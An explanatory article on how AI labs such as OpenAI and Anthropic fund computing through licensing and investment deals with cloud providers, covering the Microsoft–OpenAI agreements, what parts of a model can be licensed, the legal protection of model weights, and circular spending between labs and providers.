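# Licensing AI models to fund AI labs, and its effects on how the labs are governed

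## Why would an AI lab license its technology to pay for computing power?

Training and running the largest AI models takes more computing power than most labs own. Some labs have paid for it partly by licensing their technology to a larger company while keeping ownership. The larger company is usually a cloud provider, which rents out computers in its own data centers, and the license tends to come with an investment in the lab and a contract for the provider's computing. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The OpenAI case is the best documented because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the lab and Microsoft over its turn from charity to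 business, and the suit made years of emails, memos and testimony public.

"Compute" means the chips and data-center time needed to train and run a model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model without the lab. A company with only API (application programming interface) access sends requests to servers that another party runs, and never receives the weights. A license can grant either kind of access, so outsiders who know only that a license exists know little about how much technology the lab has shared.

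An exclusive license allows only one outside party to use the technology in the stated ways. The owner may still reserve some uses for itself, as OpenAI did. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had received an "exclusive" license while OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a California news site. A non-exclusive license lets the owner grant the same uses to other companies. A preferred partner gets first or better commercial terms but isn't necessarily the only company to get them.

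Money can move in both directions between an AI lab and its cloud provider. Under a revenue share, one partner pays the other a fixed percentage of its sales. Under a cloud commitment, the lab promises to buy a set amount of computing from the provider. The FTC staff found that some commitments had labs spend a large part of the provider's investment on the provider's own services, and called this "circular spending".

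### Why donations fell short

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless next to the competition and urged them to announce a $1 billion commitment, according to OpenAI's reply to his lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit received $137 million in cash, plus credits and discounts from cloud providers, according to OpenAI (2024).

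Meanwhile, the need for compute was growing faster than any donor could match. According to the report *AI and Compute*, the computing used for breakthrough models doubled roughly every two years before 2012, or grew about 40% a year. From 2012 to 2018 it doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders estimated that they would need billions of dollars a year to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), provisionally defined here as a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's chief scientist at the time, testified in court that they needed "a big computer".

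OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and expects to spend $50 billion in 2026, Brockman said in court (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). Rivals inside large companies had a financial advantage. Google's DeepMind lab spent $440 million in 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019), and labs whose parent companies run cloud businesses did not have to pay market rates for servers.

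For a while, cloud companies gave computing away or sold it cheaply. Court filings examined by GeekWire, a technology news site, show that Amazon's cloud arm was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million in 2016, and that Altman then negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft, spread over three years. Microsoft hoped to get publicity for Azure, its cloud service, in return. That arrangement broke down in 2017, when OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, agreed that the association with Musk and Altman would help Azure but wrote that he would not "take a complete bath to do it". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google. A few months later Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company like "a bucket of undifferentiated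 GPUs" (the chips that run most AI models). To get computing on a much larger scale, OpenAI would have to offer more than publicity.

### OpenAI's structure in 2019

One way to pay for computing power was to join a company that already had money. Musk first asked for majority ownership and control of a new for-profit OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the other founders refused because they thought giving any individual absolute control went against the mission. Musk then suggested folding the lab into Tesla, his car company. In February 2018 he forwarded, with his approval, an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and he left the board that month. An acquisition can cover a lab's computing bill for as long as the parent company is willing to pay it, but the parent then decides what the lab is for.

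Soon after Musk left, OpenAI set out its mission in the OpenAI Charter, which Clark (2018) described as recently published when testifying for the lab before the US House of Representatives in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed OpenAI to ensuring that it "benefits all of humanity". The lab declared that its primary fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes, was to humanity. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Such promises to put a public purpose before profit are mission commitments. OpenAI also expected the mission to be expensive, and wrote in the Charter of needing to "marshal substantial resources".

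In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, to raise those resources from investors. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 for the first round, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor signed a statement that OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole investment.

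The cap probably did not restrain anyone much. OpenAI planned lower multiples for later rounds and did not disclose Microsoft's. But in a July 2019 internal email that GeekWire found in the filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Investors would reach a cap that high only after a historic success, and until then they would have the same incentives as any other investor.

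### The July 2019 announcement

On July 22, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. According to their joint press release (Microsoft, 2019), the companies would build new supercomputing technology for Azure together, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing new AI technologies to market.

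Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, said in the lab's announcement that increasingly powerful AI required "a lot of capital for computational power". He said building a product was the most obvious way to cover the costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI therefore intended "to license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

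Microsoft paid the billion dollars for a stake in OpenAI LP, not as a license fee. The stake, which Brockman described as "significant but not majority", came with the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the investment was all cash, with no Azure credits. Packt Hub reported that OpenAI could draw the money as needed and planned to spend it within five years. Altman said that most of it would go on computing, and since Azure was to be the only supplier, much of the cash was bound to return to Microsoft as revenue.

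The license gave Microsoft, which had balked at the Dota 2 servers in 2017, a reason to pay for far more computing power. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. In a confidential June 2019 memo to Microsoft's board, which GeekWire reported from the trial, Scott warned that Google was ahead in training AI, that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results, and that building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build.

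A lab can also sell shares without licensing anything, if investors will buy on those terms. OpenAI raised a little over $100 million this way in 2019, before Microsoft invested $1 billion. In March 2026 it closed a round of $122 billion that valued the company at $852 billion (OpenAI 2026). Selling shares can raise a lot of money quickly, but the buyers expect a return and often a say in how the lab is run. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was arguing that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity". In October 2025 it reorganized its for-profit as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to advance its stated mission and to consider the interests of others besides its shareholders (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

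Product sales, the option Brockman turned down, have not covered the costs either so far. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the lab was on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. The compute bill it projected for investors rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). A lab that spends this much will probably use every source of money it can find, and licensing is attractive because the lab keeps the technology it licenses.

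### What the plan assumed

Brockman argued for licensing over products because a license would leave the lab's researchers free to do research. This is plausible, since a licensee can take on the work of finding customers, keeping the service running and answering complaints. But a licensee that has invested a billion dollars also has reason to push for technology that sells. OpenAI's own plans were already shifting. In March 2019 it had written that it was working "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to settle how to produce a return only after creating safe AGI. Four months later, it planned to earn money sooner by licensing pre-AGI technology. By 2020 it had decided that it must show revenue before AGI in order to raise more capital, and it gives this as the reason it built its first product. Brockman had presented the license as a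 way to avoid this change. The license did not prevent it, though it did not necessarily cause it either.

The plan also assumed that OpenAI would decide what to license. Two days after the announcement, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quoted an emailed reply from Brockman, who said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. He wrote that the purpose of licensing was to fund the work on AGI, and that where licensing something "is contrary to the mission, we won't do it". *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reported that he gave a similar account at a conference in October, saying that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technologies in its products if the lab chose to license them.

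Nobody outside the two companies could check this in 2019, because they did not publish the contract. The court filings give a somewhat different impression. According to GeekWire's summary, Microsoft invested in exchange for exclusive cloud rights and "a commercial license to OpenAI's technology", with an option to invest a second billion. Both accounts can be true, since a contract may grant a license in general terms and let the lab choose what it covers. Even so, a right to refuse is harder to use when the other company supplies the computers and may supply the next billion. At the same October conference, Altman said that OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably".

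Finally, AGI was to stay outside the deal. According to Nadella's testimony, the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology once the lab reached AGI (the 2025 restructuring added such rights). But the limit was vague from the start. The joint press release refers only to "new AI technologies", without the word "pre-AGI". Brockman's announcement describes AGI as a system that can master a field "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one person. The Charter defines it differently. Software that did most paid office and factory work competently, but no better than a good employee, might come close to the Charter's standard and fall well short of Brockman's.

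## What exactly can a lab license?

OpenAI's 2019 phrase "pre-AGI technologies" could cover almost anything a lab has, from paid access to a model on the lab's own servers to the methods for making the next model. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) lists weights, architectures (a model's design), training recipes and alignment procedures among the assets that make up a model. A contract can license any of these separately. The more a lab hands over, the less it can do if it later objects to the licensee's conduct, and the better the licensee's position if the lab goes out of business.

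### From API access to know-how

API access reveals the least, because the customer never gets a copy of the model. If the lab objects to what a customer is doing, it can close the account. If the lab shuts down, the service stops, and the customer keeps only its own software and the answers it saved. Customers can reduce these risks by using several suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that the US defense department had announced it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

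A company can send a model many prompts, save the answers, and train a second model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes how Stanford researchers used the weights of Meta's Llama model and a set of answers from ChatGPT to build Alpaca, a small model whose output resembled ChatGPT's. Labs forbid this in their terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, bar customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". So API access can give away some of a model's abilities, though not its weights or the methods behind it.

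A lab can also put a copy of its model's weights on a partner's cloud, where the partner sells access to its own customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, points out that serving a model at scale means using rented chips and shared data centers, and that the same weights stay in use over millions of requests. But hosting a model doesn't by itself give the partner a right to use it for other purposes. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud arm became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon could hold that right to sell a service without any right to study the underlying models.

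If the lab objects to something the host does, the contract determines whether the host must take the copy down. If the lab disappears, the host can keep running the model as long as it has the code and usable weights, but the contract also determines whether it is allowed to. A host that only rents out servers for the lab to operate probably won't have that right.

A licensee that receives the weights and the code can run the model wherever it likes, and the lab can't turn it off. If the lab objects to how the model is used, it has to go to court or withhold its next model. *CloakLM* says the trained model is "the entire product" for many providers, and that a competitor with a copy could fine-tune or sell it at negligible extra cost. The code matters less than the weights. Henderson and Lemley note that anyone with the weights can usually rewrite the inference software (the program that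 runs the model) without much trouble, though very small differences sometimes stop the model from working properly. If the lab closes, the licensee still has a working model, but it will fall behind because the weights don't show how to train a successor.

Fine-tuning rights let the licensee train the model further on its own data. If the licensee does this through an API, the lab keeps the altered copy and can withdraw it, whereas a licensee that has the weights keeps the copy itself. Either way, the licensee may be able to change more than the lab intended. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning through OpenAI's API produced a version of ChatGPT without safety guardrails.

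The contract also needs to specify who owns the altered model. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing contract terms for joint research by universities and companies, suggests that when a project starts from public weights, the original weights stay open and the fine-tuned ones belong to the company whose private data went into them. This rule would be hard to apply to a closed model, because the fine-tuned copy still contains nearly everything the lab paid to train. When its license ends, a licensee may therefore have to delete its own improvements along with the lab's model.

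Research methods and know-how usually reveal the most. They include training recipes, the results of failed experiments, and a sense of what to try next. A licensee with this knowledge and enough staff and compute can build its own models. The lab can stop sharing and can sue over misuse, but it can't make the licensee's engineers forget what they learned. If the lab closes, the licensee can continue the research. Nadella testified that Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" as well as a license, Piedmont Exedra reported, and the Microsoft employees embedded at OpenAI were one way to learn what nobody had written down.

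Microsoft has since released its own MAI family of models. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that Nadella described this as a move from "consuming a frontier model to fully participating at the frontier", and concludes that OpenAI in effect helped train its biggest rival. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's methods contributed, since Microsoft also had its own researchers and a great deal of money. But in 2019 Scott had called building a program without OpenAI "time-consuming and risky", so years of access to the lab's work probably helped.

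Labs sometimes guard a model's weights more closely than the know-how used to build it. OpenAI published a paper describing how it built GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but kept the weights private. *Position* notes that Google did the same with its PaLM model. At that time, a rival could read about the method for free but lacked the trained model and the compute to make one.

### The GPT-3 license of September 2020

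OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, its first commercial product. The model had 175 billion parameters, or weights, and Microsoft (2020) called it the largest and most advanced language model in the world. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API, according to OpenAI (2020).

On September 22 the two companies announced a license but described it differently. Scott wrote that Microsoft was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and did not use the word "exclusive". Neither announcement gave a price. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model* reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, the license gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3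 model", which would let it build the model's abilities directly into its products. Gizmodo asked which uses were exclusive but got no immediate answer.

Microsoft almost certainly received the weights too, although neither announcement mentions them. Code alone would have been little use for putting GPT-3 into products, because the model's abilities come from training, which sets the weights. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 agreement also says Microsoft "retains" its rights to model weights, which implies it already had those rights.

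OpenAI wrote that the license had "no impact on continued access to the GPT-3 model through OpenAI's API", and that it planned to offer future models in the same way. Other customers could send prompts and build applications on the answers, but they couldn't run GPT-3 on their own machines or examine how it worked. The API ran on Azure, so OpenAI's sales to these customers also meant business for Microsoft's cloud.

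InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) points out that Microsoft's license was exclusive even though OpenAI could keep selling access to the model. This was possible because the exclusivity applied only to other outside companies. OpenAI reserved the API business for itself and gave only Microsoft deeper access. Some lawyers call this arrangement a "sole" license and use "exclusive" only when the owner is shut out as well. Microsoft's competitors in cloud computing lost the chance to get a copy of GPT-3 to build into their own services.

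In his 2026 testimony, Nadella listed OpenAI's freedom to sell its own technology among Microsoft's contributions to the partnership, along with $13 billion of investment and custom-built supercomputers, according to Piedmont Exedra. A lab that owns its technology doesn't normally need a licensee's permission to sell it. If Nadella's description is right, OpenAI had to negotiate to keep a right it started with, and a broader exclusive license could have removed that right.

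Many people took the word "exclusive" literally. One Twitter user wrote that OpenAI was supposed to "democratize this tech", and another suggested renaming the lab "ClosedAI". Two days after the announcement, Musk posted: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Microsoft's lawyer read the exchange out at the 2026 trial to argue that Musk had known the basis for his complaint but waited too long to sue (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk answered that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI could release its technology to the public.

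The license did not stop the public from using GPT-3, so "captured" was an exaggeration if it meant that. But Altman's reassurance may have been too generous. OpenAI's summary of the October 2025 agreement lists among the changes that the lab "is now able to release open weight models" (models whose weights anyone can download) if they meet certain capability criteria. This suggests that an earlier version of the contract restricted such releases, though not necessarily the version in force in 2020.

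### What the October 2025 agreement covers

The 2020 announcements named only one model. By January 2025, Microsoft (2025) was describing rights to "OpenAI IP (inclusive of model and infrastructure)" for use in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. It listed the exclusivity of OpenAI's API to Azure separately, and a partner can lose one of these rights and keep the other. The license let Microsoft use the technology itself, while the API exclusivity made Azure the only cloud through which other companies could reach OpenAI's models by API.

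In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that divided the technology into categories. According to OpenAI's (2025) summary, Microsoft has rights to "both models and products". The summary does not define these terms, but it defines research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. Microsoft's rights to research IP end sooner than its rights to models and products.

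The summary then lists what research IP excludes: "model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code", as well as "any IP related to data center hardware and software". Microsoft still "retains these non-Research IP rights", according to the same sentence, and IPKat (2026), a blog on intellectual property law, reads it the same way. Because weights and code are not research IP, the earlier end date doesn't apply to them.

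The dividing line roughly separates using a model from knowing how to make the next one. A company with the architecture, weights and inference code can run a model, and with the fine-tuning code it can also adapt it. It would need the confidential methods to train a comparable model from scratch. The separation is imperfect, because an experienced team could learn a good deal about how the lab works from the architecture and fine-tuning code.

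Under the summary, models that OpenAI keeps for internal use count as research IP, although weights generally do not. This probably means that the whole unreleased model, including its weights, is research IP until OpenAI turns it into a product. If so, OpenAI's decision about whether to release a model would also affect which of Microsoft's rights apply to it. This could become the most valuable part of the definition if a lab's strongest models stay internal for long periods. How long a model may remain "intended for" internal use is unclear from the published wording.

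According to the summary, "Microsoft's IP rights now exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware". The word "now" suggests that the earlier terms were broad enough to include it, or at least that someone might have argued so. The exclusion probably covers the design of a device. It is less clear whether it also covers software written for the device, and Microsoft could presumably still use any OpenAI model that the device relies on.

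The agreement also split distribution rights by type of product. API products that OpenAI develops jointly with other companies had to run on Azure, while products without an API could run on any cloud. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped this restriction in April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the amended agreement lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's license to "OpenAI IP for models and products" is no longer exclusive. Microsoft can still use the models and products it could use before, but it has lost the assurance that Amazon or Google won't get the same license. The April announcement does not mention research IP.

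### What the law protects

An ordinary software license gives permission to copy a program, which would otherwise infringe the owner's copyright. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that this doesn't work well for AI models because copyright probably doesn't cover their weights. If they are right, people may not need a conventional license to copy the weights.

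Henderson and Lemley conclude that model weights and outputs alike are "largely not copyrightable". Their main reason for weights is that they are functional. Copyright protects expression, not procedures, and weights are a very long list of numbers that determines how a computer turns an input into an output. Authorship is also a problem, because a training algorithm sets the numbers and no person picks them. A lab could reply that its staff chose the data, the architecture and the training settings. But nobody can foresee the individual weights from those choices, and courts may find the connection too weak. The code around a model has a stronger claim to copyright when people wrote it, although it is also the easiest part to replace.

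*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also finds that weights lack a valid author, but suggests that the European Union's database right could protect them. This right rewards investment in assembling a database and does not require originality. It applies to collections of items that a user can retrieve independently, and the paper treats each weight as such an item. But a single weight means nothing without the others, so a court might well reject the claim that a model is a database. The United States has no equivalent right.

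The most relevant official guidance of 2025, a US Copyright Office report on AI training, addresses whether weights contain copies of other people's works. The Office took the view that because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, anything contained in them is a fixed copy too. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) disputes this and objects that the Office cited no case in support. The Office's position would not give labs a copyright in their weights, and it could make weights riskier to license. A company that copies a model onto its own servers might also be copying the protected works inside it, whereas an API customer never holds the weights. That company has good reason to ask the lab to cover its legal costs if authors sue.

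Trade secret law fits better. It protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on guarded servers can qualify even if they have no author. So can training methods, which is presumably why the definition of research IP refers to "confidential" methods. Protecting these secrets can delay training. Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 IPO prospectus that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to improve its safeguards against theft of weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

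Each licensee that receives the weights is another place they could leak from, and a lab can lose trade secret protection once its secret is public. Trade secret law also does not stop rivals from discovering the same methods independently. Distillation is harder to classify, but the law generally allows people to work out how a product functions by studying it, so a lab that wants to prevent distillation mostly has to rely on its terms of use.

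That leaves contract, which can forbid things that copyright and trade secret law don't, but binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley note that if a user posts a model's answers online, a competitor can train on them because it never accepted the lab's terms. In the United States, federal copyright law can also override state contract law, and courts disagree about whether to enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. Terms that forbid competition may conflict with antitrust law. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that labs had suspended some accounts but that none had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use.

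Their doubts apply less to a deal like Microsoft's. They wrote mainly about standard terms that millions of users accept without reading, and about people who never accepted any terms. Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated their contracts with lawyers on both sides, so either would find it very hard to claim that it hadn't agreed. Copyright law could still override a particular clause, but the two companies depend on each other for money and computing, which gives them more reason than an anonymous user has to keep their promises.

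### What a contract is worth without copyright

Even if weights have no copyright protection and the license is only a contract, the licensee still gets something valuable, because the lab delivers files that it would otherwise keep secret. The licensee may also get help from the lab's engineers and a right to future models. In a license like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, the files, help and future models are likely to be worth more than the legal permission. For example, permission to use GPT-3 would have been worth very little to a company that had no copy of it.

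An exclusive license that rests on contract alone amounts to a promise by the lab not to supply anyone else. The licensee can sue the lab for breaking that promise, but it can't use the contract against a company that distills the model or obtains leaked weights, since that company promised nothing. Trade secret law might help against a thief or someone who knowingly deals with one, but hardly against a rival that develops a similar model by itself. An exclusive license is therefore worth most while the model is well ahead of its competitors.

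The lab's position has a similar weakness. It can sue a licensee that exceeds the agreed uses, and a licensee that needs the lab's next model may be deterred from exceeding them. But that deterrent disappears if the licensee learns to build its own models or the lab stops producing anything it wants. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). For the weights, those rights may consist largely of OpenAI's promises and whatever copies Microsoft already has.

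The legal basis also matters if the lab goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company in the United States can often reject its existing contracts. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for licenses of intellectual property, which the Code defines to include trade secrets and copyrighted works. The licensee may keep using what it licensed as long as it keeps paying royalties, but it can't force the bankrupt company to supply improvements. Secret weights would probably be covered as trade secrets. Even then, a licensee with only API access couldn't use the model after the lab's servers shut down, unless its contract had also required the lab to hand over a copy of the weights.

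### Charging for weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights and still charge certain users. A published model is no longer a trade secret, so the license depends on a copyright that may not exist and on a contract that people accept by downloading. The developer also can't recall copies, which keep working even if it objects to how they're used or goes out of business.

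Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, describes the license as relatively permissive, allowing companies to download Llama, adapt it and use it commercially without a fee, within some limits. The license for Llama 2, released in 2023, required companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get separate permission from Meta, which could set its own terms. That threshold affected only a handful of Meta's largest rivals. The license also prohibited using the model or its output to improve other large language models. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta dropped this rule for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the names of models they derived from it.

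Meta has also earned money from companies that host Llama. A filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, became public in March 2025 and described agreements that give Meta a percentage of what hosting companies earn from Llama's users. The standard license doesn't require hosts to pay this share, so these were separate deals. A large cloud provider might accept one in return for technical help and early access, or to avoid a dispute over terms that no court has tested.

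Mistral, a French lab, has charged for commercial use more directly. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a license that allowed only research and other non-commercial use. A business had to buy a separate license to run the model commercially on its own machines. But in December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that permits commercial use for free. That same month it released Devstral 2, a coding model whose free license excludes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

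A threshold that exempts small users makes sense for a lab that can't easily enforce its terms, because pursuing those users would cost more than they could pay. A large company is easy to identify, has lawyers who read licenses, and will often pay to remove a legal risk even if the lab might lose in court.

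## How does the money move, and does it cover the computing bill?

A fee for using a model is one of several payments between a lab and a partner like Microsoft, and it may be the smallest. The lab pays the partner much larger sums for computing. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of the 2026 trial, Microsoft drew income from OpenAI through payments for Azure, a "profit share" and a return on its shares, on top of its license. The profit share is probably what OpenAI's announcements call a revenue share. Under a revenue share, OpenAI pays Microsoft a cut of its sales even when it loses money, whereas it would then owe nothing under a profit share.

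Microsoft's money reached OpenAI mostly as investment, with rounds of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Until April 2026 Microsoft also paid OpenAI a revenue share. This was the part of the deal most like an ordinary license fee, since it presumably rose and fell with what Microsoft sold using OpenAI's technology.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A cloud company buys a quarter of a lab in a deal that includes a license to the lab's models. The two companies make four payments in the first year.

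| Payment (illustrative) | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 25% stake, license included | Cloud company | $10.0 billion |
| Computing | Lab | $8.0 billion |
| 20% of the lab's $5 billion of sales | Lab | $1.0 billion |
| 20% of the $3 billion the cloud company earns from products built on the licensed model | Cloud company | $0.6 billion |

The cloud company pays the lab $10.6 billion and gets $9 billion back through computing fees and the revenue share. The lab's customers pay it another $5 billion, which leaves the lab with $6.6 billion for salaries, data and everything else.

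The cloud company has paid out only $1.6 billion in net cash, but it also has to run the servers. If supplying the computing costs $6 billion, the stake and the license have cost the company $7.6 billion, not $10 billion. That saving depends on the servers otherwise standing idle. If other customers would have paid full price for them, the company has given up $8 billion of sales to serve the lab, and the total cost is $9.6 billion.

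The deal also looks better in the cloud company's accounts than in its bank balance. The company reports $9 billion of revenue from the lab and records the $10 billion it paid for shares as an asset, not an expense. If the lab's value later triples, the stake is worth $30 billion on paper, but it brings in no cash until the cloud company sells shares or the lab pays dividends.

The lab's difficulty begins in the second year, because the $10 billion was a single payment and the computing bill recurs. If nothing else changes, the lab takes in $5.6 billion and owes the cloud company $9 billion before paying salaries. Unless its sales grow very quickly, it will need another investor. The $0.6 billion that the cloud company pays to use the model covers 7.5% of the computing bill.

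### Circular spending

In real deals, the cloud company tends to invest in the lab at the same time as the lab promises to buy computing from it. FTC staff called this pattern "circular spending" and compiled the amounts that the press and the companies had reported by January 2025.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
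| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These figures mix money paid with money promised. The Google figure, for example, adds an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion to an earlier $550 million. The Amazon commitment leaves out anything Anthropic promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion, in November 2024. Even so, Anthropic had apparently agreed to buy more computing from Google than Google had agreed to invest.

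One cloud provider had claimed publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate and negotiated by separate teams. FTC staff doubted this after reading internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity to secure a large cloud commitment. Another document set out what would happen if the lab ran out of money. The provider expected to "at least make back" its spending on equipment, and could rent the servers to someone else or use them itself if the lab defaulted.

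That reasoning helps explain why a cloud company will invest in a lab that an ordinary investor might find too risky. If the lab fails, an investment fund loses everything it put in, while a cloud provider has already received part of its money back as payment for computing and still owns the data centers. This protection is limited, because the servers cost money to build and run, and if a large lab fails because demand for AI has fallen, the provider may find few other customers for them.

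Circular spending makes two common measures less reliable. A lab that announces a $10 billion investment may be able to spend only a small part of it freely, and a cloud company that reports fast-growing sales may owe some of that growth to money it invested in the lab. The transactions are still real, because the lab receives computing and the provider bears the cost of supplying it. The FTC staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

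The providers also gave the labs discounts, some of which were much larger than certain advertised discounts, according to the FTC staff. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI servers to customers who committed for three years. The staff did not study other large customers' private discounts, so it is hard to know how unusual the labs' terms were. If a lab got a larger discount than a similar customer would, the provider could be using the extra discount to pay for a license with computing instead of cash.

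Since January 2025, OpenAI's purchase commitments have grown much faster than Microsoft's investment. In its annual filing for the year to June 2026, Microsoft put its total funding commitment to OpenAI at $13.0 billion, the same figure it gave in September 2024, and said it had paid $11.9 billion of that. OpenAI had earlier committed to unspecified "billions" in purchases, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services.

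Both the investments in Anthropic and its spending commitments have grown. In April 2026 Amazon, by then also an investor in OpenAI, agreed to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic announced at the same time that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Google agreed that month to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, and up to $30 billion more if the lab met certain targets.

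The phrase "circular spending" describes OpenAI's position less well than it once did, because a $13 billion investment can't pay for $250 billion of computing. Most of the money OpenAI now pays Microsoft must come from customers and other investors. The risk has also spread. In 2019 Microsoft was largely supporting its own customer, but a large part of its expected cloud revenue now depends on whether others keep funding OpenAI.

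### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice what it had paid into the lab in seven years. In the following quarter, which ended on September 30, it recorded $10 billion, or about 11% of its total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. The previous year's quarterly average was about $6 billion. The $10 billion was more than Microsoft made that quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses for PCs and its Surface devices.

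Neither total separates computing from the revenue share. The annual figure is "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments", and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes that the quarterly figure's make-up is just as unclear. But OpenAI's sales limit how much the revenue share can have contributed. At the reported rate of 20%, the share on OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue in 2025 would have been $2.6 billion at most. For the share to make up half of the $24.1 billion, OpenAI would have needed about $60 billion of sales in twelve months. Its sales were probably higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but hardly by that much, so most of the $24.1 billion was almost certainly payment for computing.

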